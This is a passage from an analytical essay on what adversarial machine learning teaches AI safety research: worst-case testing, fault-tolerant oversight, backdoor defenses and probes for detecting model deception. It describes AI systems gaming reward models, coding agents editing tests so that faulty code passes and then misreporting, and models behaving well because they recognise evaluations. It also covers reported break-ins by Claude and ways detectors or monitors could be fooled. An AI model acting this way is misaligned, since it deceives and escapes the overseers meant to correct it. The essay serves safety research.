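Carlini anticipated the objection in his talk. He said that he thinks about attackers because they help estimate the true worst case. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, then the model won't do it by chance either. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the model misbehaves in situation $s$. Let $S$ be all the situations an attacker could create, and suppose that they include every situation that arises in ordinary use. Then

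$$\text{average of } f(s) \text{ in ordinary use}\;\le\;\max_{s\in S} f(s)$$

The reply is mathematically correct, because an average can't exceed the maximum. If the worst case is safe, ordinary use is safe too, with or without an attacker.

In practice, testers know only the worst case they have found, as the failed image defenses showed. Carlini's reply depends on an attacker who searches well, but his main complaint about language models is that nobody knows how to search well. The two arguments are consistent only if he means an ideal attacker, and no developer has access to one. A failed attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence about failures that happen by chance than a failed attack on an image classifier would be.

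The reply also holds only if testers can recreate the situations that matter. Before the four break-ins, an attacker could in principle have put Claude on the open internet and told it that everything was simulated. That situation came about by mistake, and the testers apparently hadn't planned for it. The incidents were also hard to find afterward. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, and later widened the search to 481 million. The incidents show how easily testers can fail to anticipate a real situation. They don't refute Carlini, because nobody had first tried hard to produce the same behavior and failed.

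The gap is more serious when a model can recognize tests. A language model might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, which image classifiers don't do. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk report, along with misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. If the second explanation is right, an attacker could fail every time in a test environment and still learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

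Chance may also be the wrong comparison, because an AI system, like the cleaning robot from 2016, may find errors in its reward by searching for high scores. A capable system trained against a weaker overseer could search better than any human tester. To rule out that kind of failure, a developer would need evidence from attackers at least as capable as the system.

A successful attack also doesn't show that a model will fail in ordinary use, because the inequality holds in only one direction. A chatbot could be easy to jailbreak and still behave well for everyone who isn't trying to break it, just as a classifier can fail under attack but tolerate random noise. Robustness to every attacker would prevent accidental misbehavior, but an aligned system may not need nearly that much robustness.

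## What the history advises about choosing safety problems

If an aligned system does not need complete robustness, safety researchers have some choice about which problems to take on. Several people who worked on adversarial examples have given conflicting advice on how to choose.

### Realistic attackers or exact sub-problems

Gilmer and colleagues wanted anyone who claimed to improve security to start from a real system and, ideally, an attack already used against it. They admired an older paper by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling the words that filters look for and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. The filter still made mistakes, but it dealt with a common attack of the time. Researchers with no real system to protect should give another reason for their work, such as learning why networks fail.

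Gilmer and colleagues also suggested a different way to score models, because nobody can reliably compute the worst case inside an ℓp ball. Researchers would collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, train on some, and test on the others. For example, they could train a model on rotated digits and test it on digits with lines drawn across them. Such a score is hard to get badly wrong, but it measures how well a model performs on unfamiliar changes, and a model that performs well on those may still fail when someone searches for its weaknesses.

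Rando and colleagues also want each paper to state its purpose and reviewers to judge it by that purpose. A paper about real-world security may study a vague problem if the possible harm is clear and immediate. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should study a small, formal problem, such as ℓp robustness. They argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited problems have little hope of making progress on broad ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that solving a small problem would help with a broad one.

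Schwinn and colleagues describe small problems of this kind for language models. One is to test whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which is much easier to check than whether an answer is harmful. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and challenge attackers to extract the key. Because the trigger guarantees that a successful attack exists, any attack that fails is too weak, whereas a failed attack on an image defense could also mean that the defense is strong. This makes the hidden key a good test of attacks, although an attack that finds a planted weakness may miss unplanted ones.

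Some researchers want academics to work on open models and use standard attacks and shared leaderboards. Small open models are good enough for this, because nobody knows how to make even those robust. For commercial models, companies could keep fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that simplified problems can widen the gap between academic research and real threats. For example, people discovered that most leading chatbots would answer a forbidden request if it was put in the past tense. Automated attacks had missed this, and a researcher working on slurs or hidden keys would probably have missed it too. Schwinn and colleagues intend the simplified problems to complement research on real systems but don't settle how to divide effort between the two.

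### Problems that need less robustness

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised avoiding any alignment problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. He said there were many ways to do this but didn't name any. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which FAR AI had published the year before, made specific suggestions.

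The essay examines proposals that use a helper model to train or check a main system. It gives subjective ratings of whether the main system could exploit the helper's mistakes and whether it would have an incentive to.

| Proposal | The helper's role | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Scores the main system's behavior during training | Medium | High | High |
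| Scalable oversight | Helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Helps the main system learn to copy demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation | Answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and the main system learns from the answers | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing | Looks for faults in the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

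The differences come mostly from incentives, because a system rewarded by a helper gains from the helper's mistakes. In amplified imitation, the copies can easily find one another's weaknesses, but they have an incentive to avoid questions that would cause errors. One bad answer could still spread to the answers that depend on it.

An auditing tool is safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling it, can't practice against its tests and may have no information about which tests will be used. But a company is unlikely to discard an expensive system over one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and test again, and after enough rounds the system may pass the check and still have the fault.

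FAR AI therefore favors "fault tolerant" methods, which should work even if some helpers are vulnerable. Developers can keep the main system from querying its auditors, or use several very different auditors so that fooling one doesn't fool them all. They can also limit how hard the main system searches for a high score, for example by drawing several actions from a model that imitates people and choosing the one with the best score.

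The cleaning robot described earlier shows why this helps. By searching all million of its possible actions, it always chose one of the ten that its reward model badly overrated. If it instead drew 100 actions at random and took the one with the best score, the chance of choosing an overrated action would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.1\%$$

The robot would usually still find a good action, since the best of 100 random draws is typically in about the top 1%. But the chance of at least one bad choice rises to 63% over a thousand such decisions. Limiting the search is therefore much more useful against errors that a developer can tolerate occasionally than against an error that would be catastrophic even once.

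Another proposal is to roll the main system back to an earlier checkpoint whenever people correct the overseer, and then resume training. This way, the overseer only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

Ordinary training with human feedback may already be more tolerant of errors in the reward model than FAR AI's ratings suggest. If people correct the reward model often enough, it only has to be right about the kinds of output the system currently produces. But the system could be rewarded for deceiving the overseer before anyone notices, and later corrections could then teach it to deceive more skillfully.

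Fault-tolerant methods also need testing, but testing them can be easier than finding a worst-case input. A researcher can put an error into the helper and see whether the main system learns to exploit it. As with the hidden key, the researcher knows in advance that the weakness exists.

### Why easily adopted problems drift

The ℓp problem was easy for conferences to adopt because it had exact rules, a single score and experiments that needed few resources. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions trained models directly to improve the score and didn't seem to help against other kinds of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the number of papers that exact rules are good at attracting researchers and that it is important to define where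 the rules apply.

The features that attracted researchers to the problem also made it easy for them to lose sight of the concern that motivated it. A student can improve an exact score without knowing why anyone cared about it, and a reviewer can accept the paper because the score improved. Neither has much reason to ask whether the score still measures anything important. Realistic studies avoid this, but they are slow and hard to compare. For example, few students can get four cars to test on altered road signs, and another group with different cars might get a different result.

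Asking researchers to state what a score does and doesn't show would help only a little, because a sentence about limitations is easy to write and readers can easily ignore it. Goodfellow had openly called the standard setup a toy game, yet researchers kept presenting it as security in their papers.

A more useful statement would name a real outcome that the score should predict, so that researchers could test the prediction. One such prediction was that classifiers robust to artificial changes would also do better on unfamiliar photographs. Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that this prediction mostly failed, but by then Carlini's list of adversarial examples papers had more than 1,000 entries. An earlier test with a few dozen classifiers might have persuaded some researchers to change the benchmark.

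Organizers of a new benchmark could publish a prediction like this at the start, along with a date for checking it. Most researchers could then work with the easily computed score while a few did the more laborious comparison with real outcomes. This would reconcile exact scores with realistic concerns only where the real outcome is common enough to measure. It would not work for AI catastrophes, because several would have to happen before anyone could check whether a benchmark predicted them.

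### Rewarding defenses and testing them

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field gives too little credit to defense. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. Among these papers, there were 2.1 attack papers per defense paper at security conferences and journals, but only 1.12 at AI ones. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defense papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

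The overall ratio of 1.24 depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Before deduplication, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out one review of attacks, which cited 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers this to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified defenses instead raises it to 1.92. Still, most of the reviews cited more attack papers than defense papers, as did most of the other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio.

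Zhang's explanation for the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact ratio. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, while people expect a defense to work across many models and attackers without making the system less useful. A later attack can also break the defense. Building a usable defense often takes engineering that universities can't easily do, and companies may keep their own defenses secret.

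One objection is that a young field should concentrate on attacks, since nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Zhang accepts this for some topics, but notes that the gap between work on attacks and work on defenses widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. Another objection is that the field mainly needs help putting existing defenses into use. Zhang partly agrees, but replies that defenses known only inside companies don't add to shared knowledge.

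The history of image defenses suggests a stronger objection, that researchers had plenty of incentive to propose defenses and too little to test them. The papers that exposed the flaws in those defenses would probably count as attack papers in Zhang's data, so having fewer attack papers could have slowed correction. Rewarding defenses would help only if the reward depended on the defense surviving a serious test. Zhang leaves the design of specific incentives to later work.

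Research on backdoors suggests that conferences still don't require tests against adaptive attackers. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet.

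Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only one of the defenses they tested stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping the model accurate. Another defense let an early, simple attack succeed 93.8% of the time on a smaller dataset. They recommend that every paper include its code, report the defense's running time and its effect on models without backdoors, and test both simple and adaptive attacks.

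Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that requiring adaptive attacks is not enough if designers carry them out themselves. A conference could instead give each promising defense to outside testers for a fixed number of days and publish their results with the paper. The testers would need credit even when they failed to break the defense, because a serious failed attempt is the best available evidence that the defense works but rarely leads to a paper of its own.

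Somebody would also have to pay for this testing. Outsiders broke more than 50 published defenses in earlier research, but Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer people to volunteer to test defenses for language models, which cost more to run and are harder to attack automatically. AI agents could do a cheap first round of testing, and experts could then test the defenses that survive.

### An example: detecting deception

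A detector that could tell when a language model is deceiving someone would be valuable to safety researchers. The problem can also be made exact enough for a conference. One version comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses data where a model judges whether statements are true or false. Some prompts ask for a truthful answer and others tell the model to deceive. If $t(x)$ is the correct answer for statement $x$, a reply counts as a lie when

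$$a_{\text{deceive}}(x)\ne t(x)\quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{normal}}(x)=t(x)$$

Here $a_{\text{deceive}}$ is the model's answer when told to deceive and $a_{\text{normal}}$ is its answer otherwise. The second condition excludes ordinary mistakes. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Experiments like this need few resources, and a program can label the replies.

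Every lie in this data follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. The test should include replies in which the model was told to deceive but answered truthfully. It should also include kinds of lies that the probe never saw in training, much as Gilmer and colleagues suggested for changes to images. The audit study tested three such kinds, though not every model had data for all three.

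A sensible score is the share of lies a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used the same 1% false-alarm rate to test probes on AI agents. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after misbehavior began than either a separate monitoring model or the agent's own report did. The advantage was smaller on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so the choice of score affects how good the probes look.

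Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high in practice. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is a lie and the probe catches 95% of lies. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but flag 9,999 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of the flagged replies would be lies.

People other than the probe's designers should try to break it, with full access to the probe and the model. They could rewrite the prompts, or retrain the model to lie without setting off the alarm. If $s$ is the probe's output and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, fixed before the attacks begin, the final score would be

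$$\min_{A}\;\Pr\big[s>\tau\mid\text{the model lies under attack }A\big]$$

As with images, testers can only try some of the possible attacks, so their result is an upper bound. Retraining may also make the model believe the false answer, in which case it is no longer lying. Testers would need to check that the model still relies on the true answer in other tasks. *Did you lie?* (2026) already tests lie detectors on specially trained models whose beliefs have been verified.

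A high score for a deception detector would still leave open whether it can identify strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. This is the kind of deception that most concerns Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025). In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably following a learned reflex rather than trying to make Alice believe something false.

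A model may also be role-playing. In one benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents and gives it a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing fiction, describing its own posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

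Prompts can even change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself, so calling itself Qwen wasn't a lie. Detecting known falsehoods is easier than detecting strategic deception, but they point out that it has similar problems. A probe could therefore catch every instructed lie in the toy problem and still miss a model that deceives its developers for its own reasons.

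Scores on the toy problem should instead predict how well a method detects a failure that researchers can already check. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that faulty code passes, then tell the user that the code works. The log records the edit, which is better evidence of what the agent knew than its answer to a further question would be. Researchers could rank 20 probes by their scores on the toy problem and see whether the higher-ranked probes also catch more of these false reports at the same false-alarm rate. If they don't, the toy score shouldn't guide research on deception in agents.

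Smith and colleagues warn that false reports like this may also be reflexes picked up in training, so catching them wouldn't prove that a probe detects strategic deception. But these reports are harmful either way, so a probe that catches them is useful.

The probe's value also depends on what developers do with its alarms. If they use it only to audit finished models, training doesn't directly reward a model for fooling it. If they train the model until the alarms stop, the model may become honest or may learn to lie in ways the probe misses. To rule out such lying, they would need a probe that stays accurate under a determined search for its errors. Building one is the kind of problem Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid.
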